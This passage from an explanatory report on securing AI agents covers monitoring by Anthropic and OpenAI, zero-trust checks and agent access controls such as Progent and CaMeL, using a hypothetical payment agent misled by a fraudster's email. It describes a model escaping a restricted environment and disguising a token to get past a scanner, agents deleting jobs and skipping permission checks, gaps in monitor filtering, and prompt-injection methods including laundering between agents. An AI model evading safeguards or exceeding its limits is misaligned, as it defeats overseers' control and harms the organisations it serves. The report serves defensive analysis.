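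### Have independent tests shown that behaviour analytics works for agents?

There is little independent evidence from 2026. The most relevant test, in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), addressed the slightly different problem of finding AI agents that employees run on their work computers without permission. It compared an agent with a "behavioural twin", an ordinary program that ran the same script through the same command-line tool and made connections in the same pattern. The two differed only in the outside service they contacted.

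Rules based on behaviour alone could not separate the agent from the ordinary program. They either flagged both, raising a false alarm about the ordinary program, or flagged neither and missed the agent. The study's own detector flagged only the agent, because it also checked whether the outside address belonged to a language model service.

This result shows that identity can matter more than behaviour, but not how often monitoring catches misuse. The detector checked for an agent, and a company that approves an agent already knows it is there. The same clue could also point to malware such as SesameOp, which received its commands through OpenAI's service.

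*Detecting Shadow AI* also explains why products built to spot malicious behaviour may struggle with agents. An agent normally does what its user requested, and it acts with the user's permissions. The study therefore focuses mainly on whether the company has authorised the tool. To detect a misused agent, the company also has to ask whether anyone with the right to authorise the particular action did so.

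A language model can help detect a misused agent by comparing the agent's actions with its instructions, but checking every action this way is expensive. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) proposes using simple rules to select suspicious actions, which a language model examines before they run. This reduces the cost, but the model never examines harmful actions that the rules miss.

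### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

Anthropic has published unusually detailed, self-reported figures on the agents its staff use. Anthropic is an AI developer with its own researchers to review alarms, so an ordinary business should not expect the same results.

In April 2026 Anthropic described two automated monitors, both based on its Claude models, that work after the fact. The first reads what the agent writes, including its reasoning. It covers all output from the most common agent software and 5% of other output with signs of tool use. The second also reads the material given to the agent. It checks everything the first monitor flags, a quarter of the exchanges in which common agent software takes significant actions, and 0.2% of other traffic with signs of tool use.

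The second monitor flagged about 1% of the traffic it read. Automated filters then removed 95% of those flags, leaving about 500 per million exchanges. Another tool summarised the most worrying cases for researchers, who reviewed about 50 records of agents' work each week across both monitors.

This is the base-rate problem in practice. Researchers can't read 10,000 flagged exchanges out of every million, so Anthropic has to discard nearly all of them automatically and accept that some of those discarded will be real misbehaviour. To test the filters for the second monitor, it added five records of staged misbehaviour to a day's traffic, and four reached the researchers. It had not run a similar test for the first monitor, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring how many real cases they would now miss.

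The system alerted researchers to several of the most important dangerous actions by Claude Mythos Preview, and to cases of dishonesty that nobody had noticed by other means. But it failed to report two incidents in which the model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor had flagged both, but later filters probably dropped them because the filtering focused on signs of more catastrophic risks. A company that mainly fears sabotage can easily tune its monitoring so that it misses expensive mistakes.

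A later deletion was not monitored at all. According to ai.rud.is's account of Anthropic's August risk report, an employee whose AI use was outside the logging system gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents, and old instructions allowed them to skip permission checks. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, and Anthropic learned about the unmonitored agents only because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

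The delay was much longer for the hacking tests in which Claude models broke into real companies. The earliest incident that Anthropic disclosed in July happened in April, but the company did not begin the review that found the incidents until 23 July. Anthropic monitored evaluations like these less closely than its staff's everyday use of agents, and generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

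At the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. It also added a real-time monitor for its own evaluations. If a model tries to escape the test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic also reported a problem with human review in a related system, which checks the tasks it uses to train models. Reviewers dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false positives, perhaps because people who see mostly false alarms can come to expect them. As a result, flawed tasks stayed in use too long.

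These figures probably show the monitoring in a favourable light, given the doubts that Jurkovic and colleagues raised about it.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

OpenAI has published fewer figures and more about why it changed its approach. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI paused access to the model after it did things that the company's pre-deployment tests had not predicted.

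In one case, a user told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in the restricted environment meant to block outside access, then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had given up on this step.

In another case, a security scanner detected an access token and stopped the model. The model disguised the token to get it past the scanner and disclosed this in its comments to the user. OpenAI concluded that checking one action at a time was no longer enough, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to an outcome nobody would approve.

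OpenAI's new monitor follows the entire session. If the model seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. This avoids the delay of a weekly review, but false alarms interrupt people's work. OpenAI says it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since worked to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

OpenAI tested the monitor and its other new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It did not publish a detection rate, the number of alarms or the typical delay before a pause. The model did not always misbehave again in the replays, which makes the result harder to interpret.

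Some behaviour rated "low severity" would worry an insider-threat team. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines without a good reason. It tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. A security department would probably ask an employee who did this to explain it.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that three weeks of outside testing uncovered several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on 21 July, before changes that were then under way. *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR estimates coverage at roughly 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its live safeguards, but METR has not checked this claim.

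Monitoring on this scale is also expensive. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% to computing during development. A business that uses agents but doesn't develop them would face different costs, but it would still have to pay for a second model to read the agents' work.

### Would monitoring catch the payment agent?

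In all three variants, the hypothetical payment agent sends 8,000 euros to a new bank account without waiting for the clerk to phone the supplier. Monitoring against an ordinary baseline would probably miss the payment each time, because the supplier is familiar, the amount is within the agent's limit, and the agent makes payments every day. The new account number is slightly unusual, but suppliers do change banks.

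A more specific rule would work better, such as raising an alarm whenever the account number in a payment differs from the one in the supplier's record. The clerk updates that record after making the phone call, so a properly checked change would not trigger the alarm, but all three payments would. The alarm shows that someone or something has skipped a check, and one phone call can then establish whether there was fraud. If the alarm comes after the payment, though, the company has to hope that the bank can recover the money.

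The agent's transcript would help to tell the variants apart. If the fraudster emailed the agent directly, the transcript shows that the instruction came from outside the company and that no employee asked for the change. A monitor that compares each action with the source of the instruction has a good chance of detecting this.

The transcript is less useful if the fraudster has taken over the purchasing officer's account, because the agent then appears to be following a request from a colleague who is allowed to ask for payments. The older type of monitoring may do better, since it could detect a sign-in from an unfamiliar device or at an unusual hour. An analyst who then phones the officer will quickly learn that the request was false. If the fraudster is using the officer's own computer, though, the sign-in may not look unusual.

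In the variant without an attacker, no account has behaved strangely and the email is genuine. A monitor reading the transcript can flag the skipped phone call only if it has the company's payment rules to compare with the agent's actions. Even then, an analyst who learns that the money reached the right supplier may dismiss the alarm as false, leaving the agent free to skip the call again.

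## What does zero-trust architecture check, and what does it let through?

A zero-trust system decides whether to allow a request before anything happens, whereas insider-threat monitoring often raises an alarm only after the harm is done. It mainly checks who is asking, which device they are using and what they want to access. These checks make stolen or excessive access much less useful to an attacker. They do little to stop an agent deceived by a stranger's email, because the request comes from the agent itself and the agent is allowed to make it.

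### The idea behind zero trust

Companies used to protect their networks mainly at the edge. A firewall kept outsiders out, but anyone inside, including an attacker who had got past it, could reach a broad range of systems. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards institute NIST as Special Publication 800-207, compares this to an airport where everyone past a single security checkpoint is trusted. It describes the alternative, which is to put a checkpoint as close as possible to each thing worth protecting.

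The design assumes that an attacker is already on the network. It has seven tenets, which ask an organisation to:

- treat every data source and computing service as a resource to protect
- secure all communication, including traffic on its own network
- grant access to one resource at a time, for one session, with the least permission the task needs
- decide on access by policies that can take account of identity, device, behaviour and circumstances
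- monitor the condition of every device and trust none of them automatically
- check identity and permission before allowing access, and keep reassessing both
- collect information about devices, traffic and requests, and use it to improve the policies

Rose and colleagues describe these tenets as an ideal that an organisation may not fully achieve. They also point out that a company cannot impose its internal policies on the public. It cannot, for example, require everyone who emails it to use an approved device.

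### One payment request, step by step

Zero-trust architecture has two main components. The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point, which sits between the requester and the resource, carries out that decision. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which passes it to the enforcement point.

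Suppose the hypothetical company puts an enforcement point in front of its payment system, and the payment agent wants to pay a supplier 8,000 euros:

1. **Request.** The software around the agent asks to connect to the payment system. The enforcement point holds the request and refers it to the decision point.
2. **Identity.** The policy engine confirms that the agent's credential is valid and belongs to an active account.
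3. **Device.** It checks that the server running the agent has up-to-date software, no unapproved programs and no known weaknesses.
4. **Resource.** It looks up the payment system's own requirements, and finds that this agent may submit payments from this server.
5. **Context.** It considers the time, the location, the agent's recent behaviour and any current warnings about attacks.
6. **Decision.** The engine approves the request and logs the decision. The administrator tells the enforcement point to open the connection, and may issue a credential that works only for this session.
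7. **Payment.** The agent submits the payment. The enforcement point monitors the connection and closes it when the work is finished, the session times out or an alert comes in.

The policy components communicate over a separate channel that the agent can't reach directly. An attacker who deceives the agent therefore can't simply have it rewrite the rules.

A company can require a request to meet every condition, or it can weight each signal and set a minimum score. It can also judge each request alone or consider the requester's history. Rose and colleagues prefer using history where the company's systems allow it, because the policy engine can then compare a request with the account's baseline, as insider-threat monitoring does. The engine can refuse an unusual request or ask for further proof of identity.

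NIST is not entirely clear about how often the check takes place. Its definition of zero trust refers to decisions about each request, but its third tenet grants access by the session and accepts a check made "sometime recently". A payment agent could make dozens of payments in one session. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate's joint guidance on agents, a customer support agent keeps relying on approvals from when it started up. An attacker who has compromised its scheduling tool uses those approvals to reach account functions that should have required a new check each time.

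### What the design limits

Zero trust is most useful for containing an attacker who has already got in. If every system has its own checkpoint, controlling one computer doesn't give access to the others. At Binance, by contrast, the attackers got from one engineer's computer to two more. Rose and colleagues expect a well-built system to limit a compromised account to its usual resources, but accept that it may still reach those. Zero trust might therefore not have stopped a thief with valid credentials for Binance's signing service.

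Network segmentation can contain an attacker by dividing a network into small parts, each behind a gateway. The payment agent's server could then reach the mailbox, the supplier records and the payment system, but not the personnel files. Segmentation works less well when a gateway protects a large group of systems, because a requester that gets through may be able to see resources it has no permission to use.

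Segmentation is less effective when an agent can reach both segments. The company can block all connections between its mail server and its payment system, but the payment agent has a legitimate connection to both. An instruction in an email can therefore reach the payment system through the text the model reads, where no gateway can inspect it. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends separate agents for separate functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. That could help, provided the agent that reads the email cannot turn a stranger's request into an order for the agent that pays.

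Zero trust also limits long-lived access. The thieves in the Drift case used stolen tokens for at least ten days, and Cline's exposed token still worked more than a week after the company thought it had revoked it. A credential that expires at the end of a session would have been much less useful to an attacker in both cases. But short-lived credentials don't protect against prompt injection, because the agent holds a valid one when it is deceived.

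The third limit is on outgoing connections. NIST's design focuses on access to an organisation's own resources, but a company can apply the same principle to traffic leaving its network. The payment agent's server might need to contact only the company's mail service, its payment system and one AI service. If the company blocks all other outgoing connections, an attacker who controls the server has few places to send stolen data.

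### Why an AI service's address is not enough

Many companies would put an AI service such as OpenAI's on an allowlist, which departs from zero trust because it trusts a connection based only on its address. The address identifies the company that runs the service, but not which of its many customers is using it. The SesameOp malware exchanged messages with its operators through an OpenAI account unrelated to the victim.

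A stricter rule would also check which program opened the connection and whose account it was using. Security software on the computer can identify the program, but the account is harder to check because its key normally travels inside encrypted traffic. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring tools may be unable to read most of the traffic on a company's network. They suggest analysing what remains visible, such as the source and destination, perhaps with machine learning. Those details may look quite ordinary if malware contacts the same AI service as the company's own agents.

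The company could instead block direct connections to the service and send all its AI traffic through its own gateway, which adds the company's key to each approved request. Malware using another account then could not connect to the service directly. But the company would also have to secure the gateway, and the gateway would not stop a deceived agent from sending data through the company's own account.

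### What happens when a stranger wrote the instruction

None of the seven steps above checks why the agent is requesting the payment. If a fraudster's email prompted the request, the agent's identity is still valid, its server is still healthy and it is still allowed to use the payment system. The policy engine correctly applies every check the company set, the enforcement point opens the connection, and the money goes to the fraudster.

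In 2020, Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into doing a task that the attacker had no right to perform, and that agents may face weaker sign-in checks than people do. They were writing about programs that help run a network's security, but the risk is the same for an agent that pays invoices. They did not propose a specific remedy.

The identity checks designed since then leave much the same gap. SC Media's *After the identity fix*, a commentary by engineer Nik Kale, describes a user who asks an agent to summarise a PDF containing hidden instructions. The agent follows them, changing a customer's email address to the attacker's and triggering a password reset. Its credentials are narrow and short-lived, and the record of who delegated authority to it is complete. Kale argues that these controls establish who is making a request, but not whether anyone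 asked for the action. The example is invented, but EchoLeak showed that a stranger's text can misdirect an assistant in a real product.

### Could the policies take more into account?

Zero-trust architecture allows a company to add further checks. Policies can already take behaviour and circumstances into account. Rose and colleagues also say that the people responsible for a business process should help set the requirements for the systems it uses, so an accounts department could add rules about the amount, timing or purpose of a payment.

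A spending limit wouldn't stop the 8,000-euro payment, which is within the agent's limit, and a fraudster who knows the limit can stay below it. Unusual timing is a useful warning sign when an accountant signs in at midnight from an unfamiliar place, but not when an agent works all night. Checking the payment's purpose may help more, depending on who the company requires to state it. If the agent gives the reason for payment, it will probably write "overdue invoice", because the email has just deceived it.

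To recognise the fraud, the policy engine would need reliable answers to several questions:

- Who asked for this payment, and does that person have the authority to do so?
- What exactly did they ask the agent to do?
- Where did the bank account number come from?
- Does the number match the supplier's record?
- If it is new, has the clerk confirmed it by phone?

The company already holds the supplier's record, so the fourth question is easy to answer. The monitoring rule that raises an alarm when the numbers differ could become a policy that blocks the payment. The enforcement point would need to read the payment itself, and a checkpoint that only opens and closes connections does not do that. The simplest place for the rule may be inside the payment system.

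The origin of the account number is much harder to establish. Surapani and colleagues propose keeping one record of who passed authority to whom and another of where each piece of information came from, and using both to decide whether to allow an action. In the payment case, the first record would show that the agent has authority to pay suppliers. The second would show that the new account number came from an outside email, which has no authority to redirect a payment.

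The software around the agent would have to keep the second record, because the model's own account may be wrong. Even then, it may be impossible to tell which text led to a particular action, because the model reads many texts together. A cautious company could block every payment once the agent has read an outsider's email, but this agent reads suppliers' emails all day, so it would never be able to pay anyone. Rules on individual tool calls, designed for agents, are meant to block actions more selectively.

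Extra conditions can also disrupt legitimate work. Rose and colleagues expect an initial period when a poorly tuned system refuses requests it should allow. If the policy engine becomes unreachable, work across the whole organisation can stop.

### What governments advise, and what they require

Governments have published a lot of advice on applying zero trust to agents, but the binding requirements are about zero trust in general. NIST's 2020 document is voluntary for private companies, and NIST is still collecting comments on its newer project on agent identity.

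The most detailed advice is the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on 1 May. The US National Security Agency (NSA) is another of the partners. They advise organisations to bring their controls for agents into line with zero-trust principles, and specifically to:

- check identity and permission for every request at a central policy decision point
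- keep a register of approved agents and refuse any that are not on it
- replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is done
- isolate agents from one another, and give them no ability to alter logs

Most of these measures strengthen checks on who is making a request and what they can access. For the source of an instruction, the guidance says agents should consider how trustworthy their data is when making decisions. That leaves the judgement to the model, which is what a prompt injection attacks. Beyond zero trust, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and requiring human approval for high-impact actions. A payment agent that can send 10,000 euros without approval would probably go against both recommendations.

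The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in an article carried by New Business, advises organisations to start small, apply the security practices they already have, and plan for cases where an agent fails or people lose control of it.

Two later US documents are less directly about a company's own agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, though they may also apply to organisations that use such agents. It covers incidents in which an agent breaks its limits without direction from its operator or an attacker. That definition might include an agent that skips a safeguard to meet a deadline, but not one that follows a fraudster's email. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports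 that in December CISA urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation after intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. CISA was responding to attackers' use of AI.

The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* describes a US Defense Department mandate to complete 91 "target level" zero-trust activities by 30 September 2027, and mentions governance bottlenecks and unclear criteria for when an activity counts as complete.

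### How many organisations have adopted it, and at what cost?

The available figures suggest that many organisations have started adopting zero trust but few have finished. These figures come mostly from US federal agencies and from surveys, which measure different things.

*Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026), a review by GAO, the US Congress's auditor, examined 22 civilian agencies. Almost all had plans for zero trust, but by August 2026 only five had addressed the selected federal guidance in those plans. GAO assessed the quality of the plans, not how much of the design was running, and noted that agencies were still putting zero trust in place. *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (Bracken, 2026) names the five, but its headline overstates the result.

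GAO told several departments, including Agriculture, Education, Energy, and Health and Human Services, to finish identifying the "actors" in their systems. In NIST's design, applications and other non-human entities can also request access, so a department with an incomplete list of actors may have AI agents that no policy covers.

The U.S. military's progress on zero trust was slow in early 2025. The U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* reports that the Defense Department had completed 14% of its target-level activities across 58 components, with 31 months to go. The Government Accountability Office separately reviewed 24 of the department's IT business programmes and found that four had no plan for meeting the 2027 deadline.

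More recent surveys also show partial adoption. MeriTalk surveyed 100 federal cybersecurity professionals in July and August 2026, and 23% said zero trust was operational across their whole organisation. Two companies that sell security services funded that research. Route Fifty's *From Policy to Practice* reports that only 11% of 275 federal IT and security leaders surveyed had fully integrated AI into their zero-trust design, and 13% enforced policy consistently across AI agents and their other systems. These figures are self-reported, but respondents seem to have little reason to understate their progress.

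The best-known figures from outside government are older. Gartner (2024), a research and advisory firm, reported that 63% of organisations worldwide had fully or partly implemented a zero-trust strategy. The survey it describes, from late 2023, covered 303 security leaders whose organisations had already adopted zero trust or planned to, so it is unclear how Gartner calculated the 63% for organisations in general. Gartner also said that a typical strategy covers half or less of an organisation's systems and reduces its overall risk by a quarter or less. The risk figure seems to be an estimate, since it is hard to measure attacks that did not happen.

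There is less evidence on cost. In Gartner's survey, 78% of the organisations implementing zero trust spent less than a quarter of their cybersecurity budget on it. 62% expected their costs to rise, 41% expected to need more staff, and 35% had suffered a failure that disrupted the implementation. Federal agencies told GAO that limited staffing and funding were among the reasons their plans were incomplete. None of these figures isolates the cost of extending zero trust to AI agents, which would include registering each agent and checking its requests far more often than a person's.

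### Would zero trust stop the payment agent?

The ordinary checks on the agent's identity, its server and its permissions would pass all three of the hypothetical payments. The results differ when the company adds other checks:

| Check | Fraudster emails the agent | Fraudster uses the officer's account | No attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity, server and permissions | Passes | Passes | Passes |
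| Amount and time of payment | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Purchasing officer's sign-in and device | Does not apply | May stop the request | Does not apply |
| Account number matches the supplier's record | Stops the payment | Stops the payment | Stops the payment |
| Bank details come from an approved source | Stops the payment | Stops it only if the policy looks beyond the officer | Stops the payment |

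Standard zero trust is most useful when the fraudster has taken over the purchasing officer's account. Anyone using the account has to sign in before instructing the agent, and the policy engine may keep the fraudster from reaching the agent by refusing an unfamiliar device or asking for a second proof of identity. This protection is much weaker if the fraudster controls the officer's own computer while the officer is signed in.

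The fraudster doesn't need to sign in to email the agent directly, so the first identity the policy engine checks is the agent's own. Only a rule about the bank details would stop this payment.

The same rule would stop the payment even if the email were genuine. The supplier would have to wait until the clerk returned or a colleague made the phone call, and the agent would miss its Friday deadline. But the rule would block the payment whether the agent had made a mistake or had knowingly put the deadline first. An agent determined to finish the job might look for a way around the block, but it could not change the supplier's record to make the numbers match, because the company never gave it permission to do so.

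## What do access controls built for agents add?

Access controls built for agents are meant to generalise rules like the account-number check, which would block all three hypothetical payments. They give each agent its own identity and only part of a person's authority, check every action it requests, and track where the information behind an action came from. Many of these checks run at a policy enforcement point, as in a zero-trust system, but they also depend on whom the agent is acting for and what it was asked to do.

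In tests, the strictest designs have almost eliminated successful prompt injections. But they also prevent agents from finishing a lot of legitimate work, and they are weakest at limiting the combined effect of many permitted actions.

### An identity for each agent

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) argues that an agent should act under its own identity, never its user's, and only when a user has delegated authority to it. The log can then record both the agent and the user.

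*Access Controlled Website Interaction for Agentic AI with Delegated Critical Tasks* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives a small working example. A user, Alice, separately registers three agents, for business, personal and casual use, each with its own level of trust. When Alice wants an agent to use a website, an authorisation server creates a temporary key and gives it only to an agent with the right level of trust. The business agent's key works for two hours after its first use, and the casual agent's for five minutes. The website checks that the agent holds the key, then refuses any request for data that Alice has not opened to that agent.

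If an agent has its own identity, separate from its user's, a company can suspend the agent without locking out the user. Surapani and colleagues also recommend a register of each agent's owner and permitted tools. They would require a new approval whenever an agent gains a tool, because an agent approved to read a calendar may later get access to email or payments under the same identity. Few organisations seem to track their agents this closely. The review cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems.

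Checking an agent's identity helps investigators and keeps out impostors, but it doesn't stop an agent that has been deceived. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tested several layers of protection separately. The system blocked all 151 attempts to gain higher privileges, but 96 of 206 prompt injections succeeded. Checks on the agent's identity and on which software it was running stopped none of them, because every successful request used a permitted tool on permitted data. According to the paper, this success rate is not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

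### Delegation that can only narrow

Under narrowing delegation, an agent may do only what the user's authority, its own permissions and the task all allow. Suppose the accounts manager at the hypothetical company asks the payment agent to clear the overdue invoices by Friday:

| Source of the limit | Who can receive money | Largest payment | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's authority | Any supplier | 50,000 euros | None |
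| Agent's permissions | Any supplier | 10,000 euros | None |
| Task | Suppliers with overdue invoices | The amount of the invoice | Friday |
| All three together | Suppliers with overdue invoices | The amount of the invoice, up to 10,000 euros | Friday |

The agent can't use the manager's higher limit or pay a supplier that is owed nothing. If it passes some of the work to another agent, that agent can do no more than the last row allows.

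Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, expresses the same idea formally. A scope has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the combinations of actions it must not perform (X). Two scopes combine as follows:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The combined scope contains only the permissions found in both scopes, but every prohibition found in either. Software outside the model combines them, so a deceived agent cannot give itself more authority.

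Companies can encode some of these limits in tokens. OAuth is a standard for giving an application limited access to an account without sharing the password. An extension called token exchange (RFC 8693) lets a service swap a user's token for a new one that identifies both the user and the agent acting for them. If the agent passes the work on, the next token can list the whole chain. The payment system can then log every party and check the user's rights.

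Recording the chain of delegation does not narrow an agent's permissions. Muruaga points out that token exchange does not compute a smaller set of permissions at each step or take into account what the agent has already done. Ibrahim and Li add that a token's contents are fixed once a server has issued it, while an agent may come up with an action that nobody listed. They propose checking the delegation again at every request, with conditions such as an expiry after ten seconds or a ban on use outside the company's network.

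The task row of the table is the hardest to produce, because a person or program must turn "clear the overdue invoices" into a list of suppliers, amounts and dates that a computer can check. An ordinary OAuth permission covers only whether an application may, for example, send email, and not to whom or why. Even the finished table would allow the 8,000-euro payment to the new bank account, because no row includes account numbers.

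### Rules at every tool call: Progent

Progent, a system described by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, turns the task into rules and checks every tool call against them. Each rule names a tool and can set conditions on what the agent enters into it, such as allowing a message only to a particular person. The process works as follows:

1. A language model reads the user's request, before the agent has seen anything from outside, and writes the initial rules.
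2. Ordinary software checks each call the agent proposes and blocks any call that no rule allows. It tells the agent why, so that the agent can try another way.
3. When a tool returns new information, the language model may propose revised rules.
4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, works out whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones did not. If they would not, they take effect automatically. If they would, the change needs approval.

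For example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that a colleague has emailed. At first the agent is allowed only to search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the rules must widen to allow reading and posting. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow posting only to that recipient. If instructions in a stranger's email then lead the agent to try to forward the whole inbox, it can't, because no rule allows it to send email. Adding one would widen the rules again, which requires approval.

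In the original tests, which used the now outdated GPT-4o, Progent cut the success rate of attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted prompt injections. On another benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results assume a careless user who approves every update that widens the agent's permissions. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every such update, the rate on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of the updates widened permissions.

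*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reported weaker results for Progent. When it ran an adapted version of Progent on AgentDojo, 24 of 629 attacks succeeded (3.8%) and the agent completed 59 of 97 ordinary tasks.

AgentDojo has become a weak test for the best models. *APPA* (2026) left it out because frontier models now resist its attacks without any added defence. That resistance may not extend to other prompt injection attacks. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) recorded no successful attacks on an undefended GPT-5.5, but they warn that attackers who adapt their methods have succeeded against every frontier model tested in a large trial.

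Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only the permissions a task needs. It also does not cover attacks that change only what the agent writes, so it would not have caught the false security warnings in Gemini's email summaries. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, which are hard to write by hand.

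A model asked to write the payment agent's rules for clearing overdue invoices would certainly allow payments, but might not restrict which account numbers they go to. Progent lets a company add permanent rules that the task's rules cannot override. One such rule could allow payments only to account numbers in the supplier records.

### Tracking where information came from: CaMeL

That rule works because the company already knows which account numbers are good. CaMeL, a more general design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is meant to stop an outsider's text from determining what the agent does, whatever the text contains.

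The system described by Peters-Gill and colleagues divides the work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but never the emails or documents, and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model extracts information from the emails but has no access to sensitive tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and can check before every tool call whether the rules allow that information to be used.

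The payment agent's program might read each overdue invoice, extract the supplier's name and the amount, look up the account number in the supplier's record, and submit the payment. Only the quarantined model would read the fraudster's email. The email could cause that model to extract the wrong amount, or affect which of its existing steps the program runs, but it could not add a step or change where the account number comes from.

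However, the planning model might instead write a program that takes the account number from the invoice, as many people would. The fraudster's number would then reach the payment system without altering the program. To stop this, CaMeL needs a rule that rejects account numbers from outsiders. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with such rules switched off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models. With the rules on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

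CaMeL's original evaluation recorded two successful injections. One was in practice a false positive, because the agent had quoted hotel reviews and the scoring software wrongly counted the quotation as an attack. In the other, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following the instructions in a document. CaMeL's designers put such cases outside its scope, and *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independent systems had trouble with the same cases. A user who tells an agent to do whatever a document says gives the document's author a say in what the agent does, and tracing the text to that author does not settle whether the agent should act on it.

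### How much useful work is lost?

Information tracking can block a lot of legitimate work, because ordinary tasks often involve acting on information from outsiders. For example, an agent replying to an enquiry has to take the address from it. *SPA* (2026) measured the same system with and without tracking. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared a coarse form of tracking, which restricts the agent once it has read anything untrusted, with a finer one, which checks the origin of each piece of information used in an action.

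| Test | Design | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw* | Progent | 3.8% | 60.8% |
| *SecureClaw* | CaMeL | 0% | 29.9% |
| *SPA* | Without tracking | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| *SPA* | With tracking | 0% | 29.0% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement* | Coarse tracking | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| *Formal Policy Enforcement* | Fine tracking | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The tests used different models and settings, so only designs within the same test are comparable. In *SPA*, four of 949 attacks still succeeded without tracking. Adding tracking stopped those four, but the agent completed only slightly more than half as many tasks. A company might accept that loss for an agent that makes large payments, but not for one that sorts email.

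The finer tracking nearly doubled the number of completed tasks with a very small rise in successful attacks, which suggests that much of the loss comes from crude rules. The completion rate was still below the undefended agent's 79.0%. Helping an agent recover after a refusal also matters. Removing the recovery plans from *APPA* lowered one agent's completion rate on a set of simulated company tasks to 35%, with no change in security.

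CaMeL reduces performance less for stronger models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, it lowered the scores of the five models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The planning model has to write a program before it has seen any of the data, and stronger models are presumably better at that.

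### Chains of agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, and its protection can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a coordinator used one agent to search a database and another to send messages. All three ran CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, but the database contained a planted instruction. The coordinator included the summary in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so it trusted the whole request, including the planted text. It sent the summary to the colleague and also emailed it to an outsider.

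The researchers call this "boundary laundering", and it closely matches laundering as defined earlier. The messaging agent would have treated the planted text as untrusted if it had read the database itself, but it accepted the text from the coordinator. Their remedy is to send instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model sees only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time across five models without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the remedy. These runs had no rules about how agents could use the data, so they do not show that every misleading account number would be stopped.

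Other designs limit the authority that passes down a chain of agents. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) includes a rule that keeps an untrusted agent from using a sensitive tool, even by asking a trusted agent to use it. In Muruaga's system, earlier agents' spending counts against the budget of the agent that receives the work, so passing work on does not reset the budget.

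Access controls are much harder to apply when the agents belong to different companies. Reid and colleagues observe that controls are then out of reach of the organisation that deployed the agent, and they name agent identity standards as one of the gaps. A company can limit the authority it gives a supplier's agent, but it cannot check how that agent's helpers use that authority.

### Forty small payments

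Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for controlling agents:

1. Investigators can trace every action, through each agent involved, to a responsible person.
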